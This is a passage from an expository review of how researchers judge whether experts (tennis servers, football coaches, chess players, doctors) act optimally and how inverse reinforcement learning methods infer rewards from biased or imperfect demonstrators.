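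Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, repeated the test with ball-tracking data on about 465,000 serves. When men served from the right-hand side of the court, first serves to the left won 65.0% of points and first serves to the right won 64.7%. These averages could hide differences that cancel out across matches, so the researchers also ran a separate test for each server in each match and on each side of the court. They rejected equal win rates at the 5% level in 5.06% of the men's first-serve tests, almost exactly the 5% expected by chance if win rates were equal. A typical test used only about 33 first serves, which gives the difference in win rates a standard error of roughly 17 percentage points, so the strength of the evidence comes from combining 7,198 such tests.

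The results for women fitted less well, mainly when the receiver had a lower ranking. Gauriot and colleagues explain that the receiver's choices equalise the server's win rates. If the receiver covers left two thirds of the time in the example, every mix of serves wins 65% of points, including always serving left. Equal win rates are therefore good evidence that receivers play well, but weak evidence that servers choose carefully. A better test of servers is whether their next serve is predictable. Both men and women were somewhat predictable, though higher-ranked men were less so.

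### Solving the whole service game

In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion by treating the service game as a single decision problem. Their states include the score, whether the serve is a first or second serve, and the directions of the last two first serves. The previous directions could matter because of what the researchers call muscle memory, where repeating a movement may make the server more accurate or help the receiver prepare.

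For each direction $d$ in state $s$, they estimated the chance $p$ that the serve lands in and the chance $q$ that the server then wins the point. The chance of winning the game is

$$W(s,d)=p\big[q\,W(s_{\text{win}})+(1-q)\,W(s_{\text{lose}})\big]+(1-p)\,W(s_{\text{miss}})$$

The subscripts show whether the server wins the point, loses it or misses the serve. A server who misses the first serve gets a second, and loses the point if that misses too. The researchers valued the best policy by taking the highest $W$ in each state, and the player's own policy by averaging $W$ over the player's actual serves. There were 298 states but typically only 100 to 200 service games for each pair of players, so the researchers fitted a model with 44 parameters instead of estimating thousands of separate probabilities.

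| Server and receiver | Chance of winning the game with actual serves | Choosing the best serve for the current point | Choosing the best serve for the whole game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71% | 92% | 92% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 85% | 93% | 94% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 86% | 87% |
| Federer to Djokovic | 82% | 87% | 88% |
| Sampras to Agassi | 87% | 95% | 95% |

Before rounding, Nadal's chance of winning a game rises from 71% to about 91.5%, partly because tennis scoring magnifies small advantages. If points are independent, raising the chance of winning each point from 50% to 55% raises the chance of winning the game from 50% to 62.3%. Even so, Nadal's improvement would be equivalent to winning about 71% of points instead of 59%, which is a very large gain for one of the best players in history to have missed.

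Anderson and colleagues found such gains for all ten elite pairs they studied most closely, and rejected the hypothesis of optimal play in all 99 combinations of server, receiver and court surface. Elite players had less to gain than other players.

The disagreement with earlier studies is partly about which serves to compare. Anderson and colleagues rejected the hypothesis of equal chances of winning the point for only two of the ten elite pairs when they left out previous serve directions, but for nine when they included them. Previous directions clearly affected where most players served next, but had no significant effect on the outcome for eight of the ten pairs. Anderson and colleagues suggest that receivers may adjust and so cancel out the effect. Still, the strongest rejections depend on a variable with little detectable influence on who wins, which is a weakness.

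### Estimation error and opponents who adapt

Choosing the option with the highest estimate makes the expected gain look too large when the estimates are noisy. Suppose a player wins 65% of points when serving in any of three directions, and we estimate each rate from 100 serves. The highest of the three estimates will average about 69%. Always serving in that direction would appear to raise the player's win rate by four percentage points, but the player would still win 65% of points.

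Anderson and colleagues recognise this danger. They tested the fixed computed strategy on 500 random sets of probabilities drawn from around their estimates, and it still beat the players' own serves. Its advantage therefore doesn't depend on the estimates being exactly right, but the test doesn't remove the bias, because the random sets are centred on the same estimates. In the example with three directions, the chosen serve would still appear to win about 69% on average. Testing the strategy on new matches would avoid this problem.

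The other difficulty is that receivers adapt. The computed strategies usually have no randomness. Under the one for playing Nadal, for example, Djokovic would generally aim first serves at the backhand. Nadal would eventually notice, and the gain would shrink. In the made-up example, always serving left wins 70% against a receiver who covers left half the time, but only 55% once the receiver always covers left. Anderson and colleagues therefore advise players not to adopt these strategies. They also computed randomised versions that would be harder to detect, and found smaller gains. They say the ultimate test would be a field experiment.

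### Mistaken beliefs or saved serves

Anderson and colleagues attribute the servers' suboptimal choices to mistaken beliefs. They fitted models in which servers choose optimally given beliefs that may be wrong. In the model where servers plan the whole game, Murray's serves to Djokovic are optimal only if he expected to win about 58% of his service games, but he won 72%. Models in which servers consider only the current point, or only the current serve, usually fitted better.

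As the table shows, however, a server with accurate probabilities who thinks only about the current point does almost as well as one who plans the whole game, so short planning loses the players few games. Anderson and colleagues conclude that servers optimise reasonably well but misjudge their own and their opponents' strengths. Their conclusion assumes that servers act on their beliefs and want only to win, but a server with accurate beliefs and a bad habit could make the same choices.

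*Minimax Under Pressure* studies ten of the best male tennis servers from 2010 to 2015 and separates points that could soon decide a game from the rest. With the points separated, win rates differ by serve direction, and players use their best serves more often on the important points. The paper rejects the standard equilibrium model but allows that the players' behaviour may be good strategy. If a serve becomes less effective as the receiver gets used to it, a player should save it for when it matters most. A model that assumes each serve will keep its average win rate would count holding a serve back as a mistake.

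### Players who value how they win

Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, looks at how much risk servers take rather than where they aim. A riskier serve misses more often but is harder to return. Dupuy assumes that players are perfect maximisers who may value winning a long rally more than winning with the serve alone. They choose the chances $x_1$ and $x_2$ that their first and second serves land in, so as to maximise

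$$x_1\big[f(x_1)+w\,k(x_1)\big]+(1-x_1)\,x_2\big[f(x_2)+w\,k(x_2)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the chance that a serve wins the point outright once it lands in, and $k$ is the chance of winning the point after a longer rally. A player who cares only about winning has $w=1$.

Suppose 94% of a player's safe second serves land in, and of those, 17% win the point immediately and 38% win it in a rally. Of the player's riskier second serves, 88% land in, and of those, 24% win the point immediately and 36% win it in a rally. The risky serve wins more points overall, 52.8% against 51.7%. But if the player weights rally wins by $w=4/3$, the safe serve scores 0.636 and the risky one 0.634, so the player prefers the safe serve.

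Dupuy estimated that 119 of 151 male tennis professionals, or 79%, place extra value on points won in a rally. The effect was statistically significant for 76 of them. By serving too safely, the average player lowers his chance of winning a point on serve by about 0.4 percentage points and his chance of winning a best-of-five match by 2.4 percentage points. At the 2025 US Open, this would have cost him about $33,000 in expected prize money.

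Because the model assumes that players maximise perfectly, any sacrifice of points must be a matter of taste. In 2009, Klaassen and Magnus used a similar model in which players want only to win, and concluded that servers are slightly inefficient. The evidence for taste also depends on assumptions about how $f$ and $k$ change with risk. Without them, optimality alone implies a preference for rallies in only eight players.

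Dupuy tests whether players instead serve too safely because they are afraid of missing both serves. If that were the whole explanation, the estimated fear should be unrelated to how many points a player wins with the serve alone, after controlling for serve accuracy and overall win rates. Dupuy found that they were related, which is evidence against this explanation. But players could also serve too safely because they underestimate how many points a riskier serve would win.

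### What a learner should take from the serves

The studies examine different choices, so more than one explanation could be right. Each has different implications for someone learning from the same records.

| Explanation | Copying the player | Inferring what the player wants |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play | works well against the same receiver | the frequency of a serve does not show how good it is |
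| Mistaken beliefs | repeats the mistakes | the goal is to win, so the program should correct the beliefs |
| Enjoyment of rallies | loses some points | the player may not want a program to replace the safe serve |

If the equilibrium explanation is right, assuming softmax choice leads to wrong estimates of how good each option is. Anderson and colleagues report that Nadal hit 66% of his first serves to Federer's left and 13% to his right. Under softmax, serving left must be better by $\sigma\log(66/13)$, or about 1.6 times the noise level $\sigma$. In equilibrium the two serves are equally good, and Nadal uses them in unequal proportions so that Federer can't gain by guessing where the serve will go.

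A learner whose only objective is winning can ignore the player's motives, because the records show who won each point, but it must still account for estimation error and opponents who adapt.

### Managers, coaches and chess players

Cho and Rust's *The Flat Rental Puzzle* (2010) includes a field test, which the tennis studies lack. Cho and Rust studied a large car rental company that charged the same for old and new cars and replaced them after only a few years. Cars lose much of their resale value when they are nearly new, so frequent replacement is expensive. Cho and Rust calculated that the company would make more profit by keeping cars about twice as long and discounting the older ones. The company tried the discounts at some branches, and revenue rose. This supports their prediction of how customers would respond, which was one of the main uncertainties in the calculation.

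In *Has Dynamic Programming Improved Decision Making?* (2019), Rust found that dynamic programming had transformed several academic fields, but that few firms or individuals had used it to make better decisions. He blamed the difficulty of turning messy real problems into mathematical models. That difficulty is also a reason for caution when an expert departs from a computed optimum, because the model may be wrong.

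David Romer's *Do Firms Maximize?* (2006) found a large and consistent departure from optimal play in American football. A team has four attempts to advance ten yards. On the fourth, it can try to make the remaining distance or kick, either for three points or to push the opponents back. If it tries and fails, the opponents get the ball in a better position. Romer estimated the value of having the ball at each point on the field, then compared the options. He used only the first quarter of each game, when teams can reasonably aim for the largest expected lead without worrying about the clock.

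Romer compared the fourth-down choices of professional American football teams with the choices he calculated to be better on average. In 1,604 cases where kicking was better, teams went for it only nine times. In 1,068 cases where going for it was better, they still kicked 959 times. Romer estimated that better choices would win a typical team about one more game every three seasons.

Teams so rarely went for it on fourth down that Romer had to estimate their chances of success from third downs, when teams face similar distances. This works only if attack and defence each play about as well on fourth down as on third. Offline reinforcement learning has the same problem when its logged data contain few examples of the actions being evaluated.

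Romer also recognised that coaches may have had other goals. Fans and owners may blame a coach more for a failed gamble than for a conventional loss, so kicking could be the best choice for the coach even when it is bad for the team. Teams have since become much more willing to go for it on fourth down. This is consistent with coaches having learned from the statistics, but the statistics may also have made a failed gamble easier to defend.

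Chess avoids several of these difficulties. The goal is clear, both players see the whole board, and computers now play far better than people. For positions with only a few pieces left, tables give the result of every move under perfect play. Ashton Anderson, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan used such tables in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) to study positions with at most six pieces from millions of online games. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

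The difficulty of a chess position predicted blunders better than the player's rating or the time left on the clock. The main measure of difficulty was the share of available moves that were blunders. In some positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. A model that gives each player a single noise level would miss most of this variation, and it would also be wrong to assume that an expert's demonstrations are reliable in every situation.

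Even in chess, the best move against a perfect opponent isn't always the best against a person. In a lost position, every move is equally bad according to the endgame tables, but one may set a trap that most people fall into. A learner that treats the choice between these moves as arbitrary would miss the useful skill of setting such traps.

### Doctors' decisions about tests

Doctors make high-stakes decisions, and their records usually show what happened to the patient. In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer studied which emergency patients doctors tested for heart attacks. They trained a program to predict each patient's risk from information available at the time of the visit, then looked for decisions that did not match the predicted risk.

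Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors tested many patients whose predicted risk was low, and these tests seldom found anything. Doctors also left many high-risk patients untested, some of whom later had heart attacks or died. Financial incentives or fear of lawsuits could explain why doctors order too many tests, but they don't easily explain why the same doctors miss the patients who need tests most. The researchers concluded that doctors used too simple a model of risk and gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain.

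In *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (2016), Abaluck and colleagues found a similar problem with scans for blood clots in the lungs. They report that doctors differed greatly in how many scans they ordered for similar patients. Doctors also did not consistently choose the patients at highest risk, which reduced the share of scans that showed a clot by about a third. Abaluck and colleagues estimated that choosing the wrong patients did more harm than ordering too many scans.

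A program that assumed these doctors chose optimally might infer that they care less about high-risk patients without chest pain. A more natural explanation is that the doctors underestimated those patients' risk.

### When the expert saw more than the data show

The main objection to these studies, except those of chess, is that experts often know things the records leave out. A patient who looks high-risk on paper may look well in person. Dynamic discrete choice models allow for this by adding shocks that only the decision-maker sees, but they assume that every choice was optimal.

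Information missing from the records can make an expert look worse than a bad policy. Suppose the server in the first table can see which side the receiver is covering, and the receiver covers each side half the time. The server always aims at the open side and wins 80% of points. If the records omit the receiver's position and show only that left serves won 85% and right serves 75%, a researcher might calculate that always serving left would win 85%. It would actually win 70%, because half of those serves would go to the side the receiver was covering.

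A reviewer raised a similar objection to the study by Anderson and colleagues, who replied that their estimates average over whatever players privately know, so a strategy that wins more on average is still an improvement. This reply fails in the example because the 85% is an average over only the points where the server chose left. Anderson and colleagues also point out that the chances of winning with each serve stayed stable over the years, which they would not expect if players had important private information. This is somewhat reassuring, but a server could react to the receiver's position in the same way every year.

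Mullainathan and Obermeyer had a stronger answer, because they could follow what happened to untested patients. If doctors had correctly seen that these patients were well, few of them should have had heart attacks later. The researchers also compared hospital shifts. Doctors on some shifts tested more patients than doctors on others, for reasons that had little to do with who came in, and high-risk patients who arrived during shifts with more testing did better. This is hard to explain if doctors on the other shifts had good private reasons not to test such patients.

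### Conditions for identifying a mistake

Ashesh Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, works out when researchers can detect such mistakes without knowing what the expert saw. In the case of medical tests, suppose a doctor tests everyone whose risk seems to be above some threshold. If the doctor's beliefs are accurate, each untested group must have an average risk no higher than the threshold, and each tested group must have an average risk no lower. This is true whatever private information the doctor used. For groups of patients with the same threshold, it follows that

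$$\max_x\ \Pr(\text{ill}\mid\text{untested},x)\ \le\ \min_x\ \Pr(\text{ill}\mid\text{tested},x)$$

where $x$ is a recorded characteristic, such as the patient's main symptom. If untested patients with one symptom are ill more often than tested patients with another, the doctor has made systematic mistakes.

Nobody knows how many untested patients were ill, but random assignment of patients to doctors can help set a minimum. Suppose two doctors see similar patients with nausea. The first tests 20% of them, the second tests 60%, and 10% of each doctor's tests find the illness. The second doctor therefore finds the illness in 6% of these patients, and the first in only 2%. Because the patients are similar, at least another 4% of the first doctor's patients must also be ill. They are among the 80% who weren't tested, so at least 5% of those untested patients were ill. If only 3% of the first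 doctor's tests on patients with chest pain find the illness, no private information about the patients can justify both testing that group and leaving the higher-risk nausea patients untested.

This conclusion requires the threshold to be the same for both groups. If missing the illness were much more dangerous for patients with chest pain, the doctor would be right to test them at a lower risk. Researchers therefore have to assume that some recorded characteristics affect the risk but not the threshold. They also need random assignment or some other way to narrow the range of possible outcomes for untested patients. Without these, preferences or private information could explain almost any pattern of decisions.

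Rambachan applied the method to New York City judges, who decide which defendants to release before trial. At least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The others may also have made mistakes, since the method can't detect those that some private information could explain.

### Measuring how much information would have to be missing

Many data sets do not meet Rambachan's conditions. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) instead assume that the experts chose nearly optimally and ask how much unrecorded information the experts would have needed to do so. In their example, Treatment A is better for patients with low blood pressure and Treatment B is better for everyone else. A quarter of patients have low blood pressure, but the records omit blood pressure. Someone applying ordinary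 inverse reinforcement learning to these records would conclude that B is better and that doctors choose the wrong treatment 25% of the time.

Their method first fits a single reward for all patients using only the recorded information. It then keeps that reward fixed and adds an adjustment $z_n$ for each patient $n$, looking for the smallest adjustments that make the doctors' actions look nearly optimal:

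$$\min_{z}\ \sum_n\lVert z_n\rVert\quad\text{such that the total mismatch with the recorded actions is at most }\zeta$$

The adjustment must be limited in size, because a large enough one could encode every action the doctor took and so explain any behaviour. Each $z_n$ changes the reward only in certain regions of the recorded states, so it can also show where information seems to be missing.

Benac and colleagues tested the method by hiding information. One test used a cancer treatment simulator, and another used intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure.

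| Data | Information the program could see | Actions matched without adjustments | Actions matched with adjustments | Average size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer simulator | all but one feature | 94% | 98% | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator | time and two tissue measurements | 92% | 97% | 0.91 |
| Cancer simulator | time only | 88% | 96% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | all recorded features | 63% | 89% | 5.63 |
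| Intensive care | time and weak predictors | 55% | 91% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | time only | 55% | 90% | 13.66 |

The adjustments grew as the researchers hid more useful information, and hardly changed when they hid features that carried little information about the treatment. In the intensive-care data, substantial adjustments were necessary even with all the recorded features. The doctors may have relied on bedside observations that nobody wrote down, or may have treated similar patients inconsistently. The method can't distinguish between these explanations because it assumes that the doctors were nearly optimal.

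It is best understood as a measure of how much the claim that the experts acted optimally depends on unseen information. It can be large even when no information is missing, because experts can have inconsistent habits, for example if half the doctors always give Treatment A and half always give B. If every doctor gives B to everyone out of habit, a single reward that favours B explains all their decisions without any adjustment. A researcher would need to know what happened to the patients to discover that shared mistake.

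## Experiments that infer rewards from imperfect demonstrators

In a simulation, researchers can measure how wrong an inferred reward is because they choose the true reward. They generate behaviour from it with a deliberately flawed planner, then compare the reward they infer with the one they chose. This comparison isn't possible in the field studies of doctors and tennis players, because nobody knows for certain what those people wanted.

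In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people instead of recruiting them because experimenters can't assign a real person a bias and don't know that person's true reward. Asking the person isn't a reliable way to find out, because the biases may affect the answer too.

### When biased behaviour reveals more

Chan and colleagues simulated biased people by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. Short-sighted people had a lower discount factor or planned only a few steps ahead. Optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Others misjudged how random the world was, or cared about the best moment of an experience instead of its total reward.

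The first test used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. A program that knew the person's exact bias was given up to 30 of their actions and calculated the probability of each reward. For every bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses, there was at least one strength at which the program learned more than it did from a perfectly optimal person.

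Biased people can be more informative about their rewards than optimal ones, because optimal behaviour is often the same under different rewards. In one small grid, an optimal person always took a detour around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a nearer reward was worth 1 or nothing. Someone who planned only five steps ahead went to the nearer reward when it was worth 1, so an observer could infer its value from their route.

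Chan and colleagues found the same effect with simulated drivers merging into traffic. There were four possible rewards, and the program again knew how far ahead the driver planned. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the program gave the true reward, so lower is better. Giving all four rewards equal probability results in a log loss of 1.386. The last two columns come from a second inference method.

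| Steps the driver planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity of inferred and true reward (1 = same direction) | Share of possible return from maximising the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four rewards, so the program learned almost nothing about their rewards. The more short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Even the poorly inferred reward gave a fairly good return in this task, but a reward that is mostly wrong could do more harm in another task.

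The advantage disappears if the program has the wrong model of the demonstrator. When it assumed that every demonstrator followed a softmax choice rule, its loss rose by far more than the biases had ever changed it. Sometimes the program would have done better to ignore the behaviour. With 64 equally likely rewards, ignoring the behaviour gives a log loss of 4.2, whereas misinterpreting it and giving the true reward a probability of 1 in 1,000 gives a loss of 6.9.

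In the grid, for example, a short-sighted person may walk to the smaller reward because the larger one is too far away for them to consider. A program that assumes softmax choice estimates that the smaller reward is worth nearly as much as the larger one.

The model of the demonstrator does not have to be exact. Knowing the kind of bias but not its strength often gave better results than the softmax assumption, as did modelling a short planning horizon as a low discount factor. But the program still needed the information that the person was short-sighted.

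### Learning the bias from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An analyst who attributes this to present bias might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. A better explanation is that the student misjudged how long the work would take. Because analysts can easily assume the wrong bias, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the demonstrator's bias from behaviour.

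Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a program cannot infer both a person's reward and how the person plans from behaviour without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the program knows the person's reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward and produces a policy. In the version with known rewards, they train it to reproduce the person's behaviour in 7,000 tasks. They then freeze the network and adjust the rewards in 1,000 other tasks until its output matches what the person did there. In the version without known rewards, they first train the network to copy a simulated optimal planner, then adjust the network and the rewards together.

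The test used 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. There were 12 simulated demonstrators: an optimal one, five biased ones, and a noisy version of each. The scores below are the share of the maximum reward that a program would collect by maximising the inferred reward, averaged across demonstrators.

| Planner used for inference | Six demonstrators without noise | Six noisy demonstrators | All 12 |
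|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choice | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes softmax choice | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network started near optimal, no known rewards | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| The same without the near-optimal start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact calculation with a fixed, near-optimal model | 96% | 48% | 72% |

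Learning the bias worked better on average than either fixed assumption, but Shah and colleagues concluded that this gain was small compared with the loss from using a network instead of an exact calculation. For the optimal demonstrator, exact calculation scored 98% and the learned planners less than 90%. That conclusion is fair for demonstrators without noise. With noisy demonstrators, however, exact calculation did about as badly as the network that assumed optimal choice, and across all 12 demonstrators it did much worse than both learned planners. Their results therefore favour learning the bias more than their conclusion suggests.

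The version without a near-optimal start recovered almost nothing of value, but it predicted behaviour best. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions. The exact calculation predicted 26%, partly because several actions are often equally good. Anyone choosing the method with the best predictions would have picked the one with the worst reward, which is the danger Christiano described.

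Shah and colleagues admit that it is a strong assumption that people plan the same way in every task. In Kagan's laboratory study, students often planned differently from one task to another.

### Acting well on wrong beliefs

Sometimes a person plans sensibly but misunderstands the controls. Suppose they want to go left in state B, but don't know that the two buttons there have been swapped. They will press the button they think means left and go right. A program that assumes they know the controls will infer that they prefer right.

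In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) model a person's actions as softmax choices based on the person's own beliefs about what each action does, instead of assuming that the choices are optimal. They first record the person's actions in tasks where the reward is known. To estimate the person's beliefs, the algorithm searches for the transition probabilities that make those actions most probable when used in place of the true ones in the soft Bellman equation. It can then use the estimated beliefs to infer rewards in other tasks.

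A single known task is not enough to infer what a person believes each button does, because any behaviour in it would make sense if the person believed that every button leads straight to the target. Watching the same person pursue several targets rules out this explanation. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the possible beliefs to mistakes about which button does what.

One experiment tested reward inference on a simulated user navigating a 49-square grid with scrambled direction buttons. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the rewards, but it succeeded when given the user's beliefs about the buttons, which had been learned from tasks with known rewards. Estimating beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first, so much of the success depended on the tasks with known rewards.

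Reddy and colleagues also recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, and their actions would have made more sense if the game had run more slowly. The researchers used this slower version of the physics to infer where a player was trying to go next, then fired whichever thruster would take the spacecraft there in the real game. With this help, people landed successfully much more often. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

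This is good evidence that the estimated physics helps a program infer what a player is trying to do from moment to moment. It is weaker evidence that the players had false beliefs, since someone who understood the game but reacted slowly might play the same way. The human study also did not test whether the program could infer an unknown reward.

### How much a small modelling error matters

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found a worst case similar to the one Skalse and Abate later described, along with conditions that prevent it. They measure the modelling error in a state by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real policy $\pi^*$ and the assumed one $\tilde\pi$:

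$$D(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)=\sum_a\pi^*(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a\mid s)}$$

It is zero when the two policies are identical.

The worst case concerns continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any record of angles and any model of human behaviour, Hong and colleagues construct a person who behaves as the model predicts, except that under one particular reward they are unusually likely to choose the exact angles in the record. These angles cover such a narrow range that the divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions can be as small as we like. But these unusual choices make that reward the best explanation of the record, while an analyst using the model infers a different one. The squared error in the inferred reward can exceed half the maximum possible.

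A real person is unlikely to have peculiarities at exactly the recorded angles. Hong and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring the logarithm of each action's probability to be strongly concave in the numbers $\theta$ that define the reward. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as $\theta$ rises must not become attractive again as $\theta$ rises further. Even ordinary problems can break this rule. In one nine-square grid, moving up from the centre is best when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

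If the condition holds and the data single out one reward, the expected error satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big]\le\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true reward, $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred one, and $c$ measures how sharply the fit worsens as the reward moves away from its best value. With plenty of data, the reasoning is short. If the divergence is small, the true reward fits the behaviour almost as well under the wrong model as under the right one. Rewards far from $\tilde\theta$ fit much worse, so the true reward cannot be far away.

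The theorem is less reassuring when $c$ is small. In the earlier example of a very noisy person with $\sigma=200$, a slight habit changed the inferred advantage of left from 8 to −8, a squared error of 256 from a divergence of only 0.0008. This is consistent with the theorem because $2/c$ is about 320,000 here. Hong's optimistic result and Skalse and Abate's pessimistic one are therefore compatible.

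Hong and colleagues tested demonstrators who underestimated randomness, were short-sighted or were still learning, using simulated grids and a version of Lunar Lander. In each case, smaller errors in the model of the demonstrator went with smaller errors in the inferred reward, with no sudden jumps.

They also collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, who tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad. The researchers trained one clone on all the games and treated it as the true human policy. As they moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards the clone, the estimated position became more accurate.

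This supports their view that better models of people lead to better rewards, but the test was easy. Pooling the games averaged out individual habits, and the sequence of models was certain to end at the right answer. A psychologist refining a theory of human error has no such guarantee.

### What simulated people leave out

Most simulated demonstrators have a single, fixed bias, perhaps with some noise. Chan and colleagues note that real people have a mixture of biases, some of which nobody has discovered. People can also be more consistent in some tasks than in others, as the Dutch participants were.

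A simulation can show that a method copes with a particular kind of short-sightedness, but not that people are short-sighted in that way. Giving real players a goal, as in Lunar Lander, brings researchers closer to real behaviour while keeping the reward known. Even then, players may not pursue the assigned goal, because they are bored or enjoy crashing.

### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

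Large data sets often combine demonstrations from many people. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, introduced ILEED, which uses the record of who provided each demonstration to estimate how skilled they are. It needs no rewards or rankings. For a fixed set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, it assumes that demonstrator $i$ follows

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

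where $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\rho_i$ is the person's skill, which can vary between states. Someone with a skill of 1 follows the best policy, and someone with a skill of 0 acts at random. The algorithm finds the policy and skills that make all the recorded actions most probable.

ILEED assumes that mistakes are random, rather than that everyone is optimal. Suppose one person turns left in B 95% of the time and another does so 60% of the time. These figures fit a best policy of always turning left, with skills of 0.9 and 0.2. But if one person turns left 90% of the time and another turns right 90% of the time, the method cannot identify the expert, because either one could be skilled and the other guessing. If a third person also usually turns right, the method will infer that right is best.

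In a simulated task with moving obstacles, nine of ten demonstrators acted almost randomly. Ordinary behavioural cloning scored 0.18 out of 1, and ILEED scored 0.91. The researchers had generated the mistakes with the formula above, so the test favoured ILEED. A harder test used demonstrations from six people who controlled a robot arm to place a square nut on a rod.

| Demonstrators | Success rate of best cloning baseline | Success rate of ILEED |
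|---|---|---|
| Two worst | 39.3% | 46.7% |
| Two in the middle | 45.3% | 53.3% |
| Two best | 66.0% | 72.7% |
| All six | 78.0% | 78.0% |

The two methods tied when they learned from all six people's demonstrations, although the paper describes ILEED as better in every setting. Both did better with everyone's demonstrations than with only those of the two best people, so the extra data made up for the lower average quality.

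ILEED can also combine the strengths of different demonstrators. When each of three simulated demonstrators was expert in one of three tasks and acted almost at random in the others, the learned policy scored 0.70, against 0.44 for the best demonstrator. When the demonstrators were competent at all three tasks, ILEED did slightly worse than they did.

People can also make consistent mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024; AAAI 2025) extends the idea to cover these with a method called IRLEED. It assumes that each person has their own noise level and maximises their own distorted reward, $r+\varepsilon_i$, and it estimates the shared reward $r$ and the distortions $\varepsilon_i$ together. Because the distortions could account for all the demonstrations even if the shared reward were zero, the practical version penalises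 large distortions.

IRLEED therefore works best if people's distortions differ and roughly cancel out. If three equally precise people act as if left were worth 12, 9 and 3 more than right, an estimate of the shared reward difference that keeps the squared distortions small will be near the average of 8. But if all three share a habit of turning right, the estimated shared reward will be higher for right.

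In a simulated grid, IRLEED's policies outperformed those of standard maximum entropy inference by an average of 30.3% across 121 combinations of noise and distortion. The distortions came from a distribution centred on zero, so they tended to cancel out. In Lunar Lander, with noisy and distorted simulated players as demonstrators, IRLEED scored 1.28 times as much as the best demonstrator, while IQ-Learn scored 0.68 times as much.

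For two Atari games, Beliaev and Pedarsani combined an expert program's play with human play. On Space Invaders, IRLEED scored 910 and IQ-Learn scored 755. However, the human recordings had different colours and frame rates from the simulator, so the test partly measured how well each method handled mismatched recordings. Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the inferred reward only in the grid, and they offer no guarantee that it is more accurate than the standard estimate.

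### Learning from ranked attempts

Rankings offer a way to learn from demonstrators who are all poor. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, which takes a set of attempts ranked from worst to best. It trains a network $\hat r$ to give higher-ranked attempts a higher total reward, using the formula

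$$P(\tau_j\text{ ranks above }\tau_i)=\frac{\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)}{\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_i}\hat r(s)+\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)}$$

where $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$ are two attempts. A program then learns to maximise $\hat r$ by reinforcement learning. If a robot's attempts to run cover one, two and three metres, a reward for distance explains the ranking and implies that ten metres would be better still. The program can therefore outperform every attempt it has seen.

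T-REX replaces the assumption that demonstrations are optimal with the assumption that more of whatever distinguishes better attempts from worse ones will keep improving behaviour beyond the range of the data. If the robot also leaned further forward in its longer runs, a reward for leaning would fit the same ranking, and the program might learn to lean until the robot fell over.

In tests on simulated robots and Atari games, T-REX often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration. The robot demonstrations came from partly trained programs, and the researchers ranked them by true reward. People may rank less reliably, although Brown and colleagues report that T-REX also worked with considerable errors in the ranking. T-REX could also learn from the attempts of an improving novice, by treating later attempts as better.

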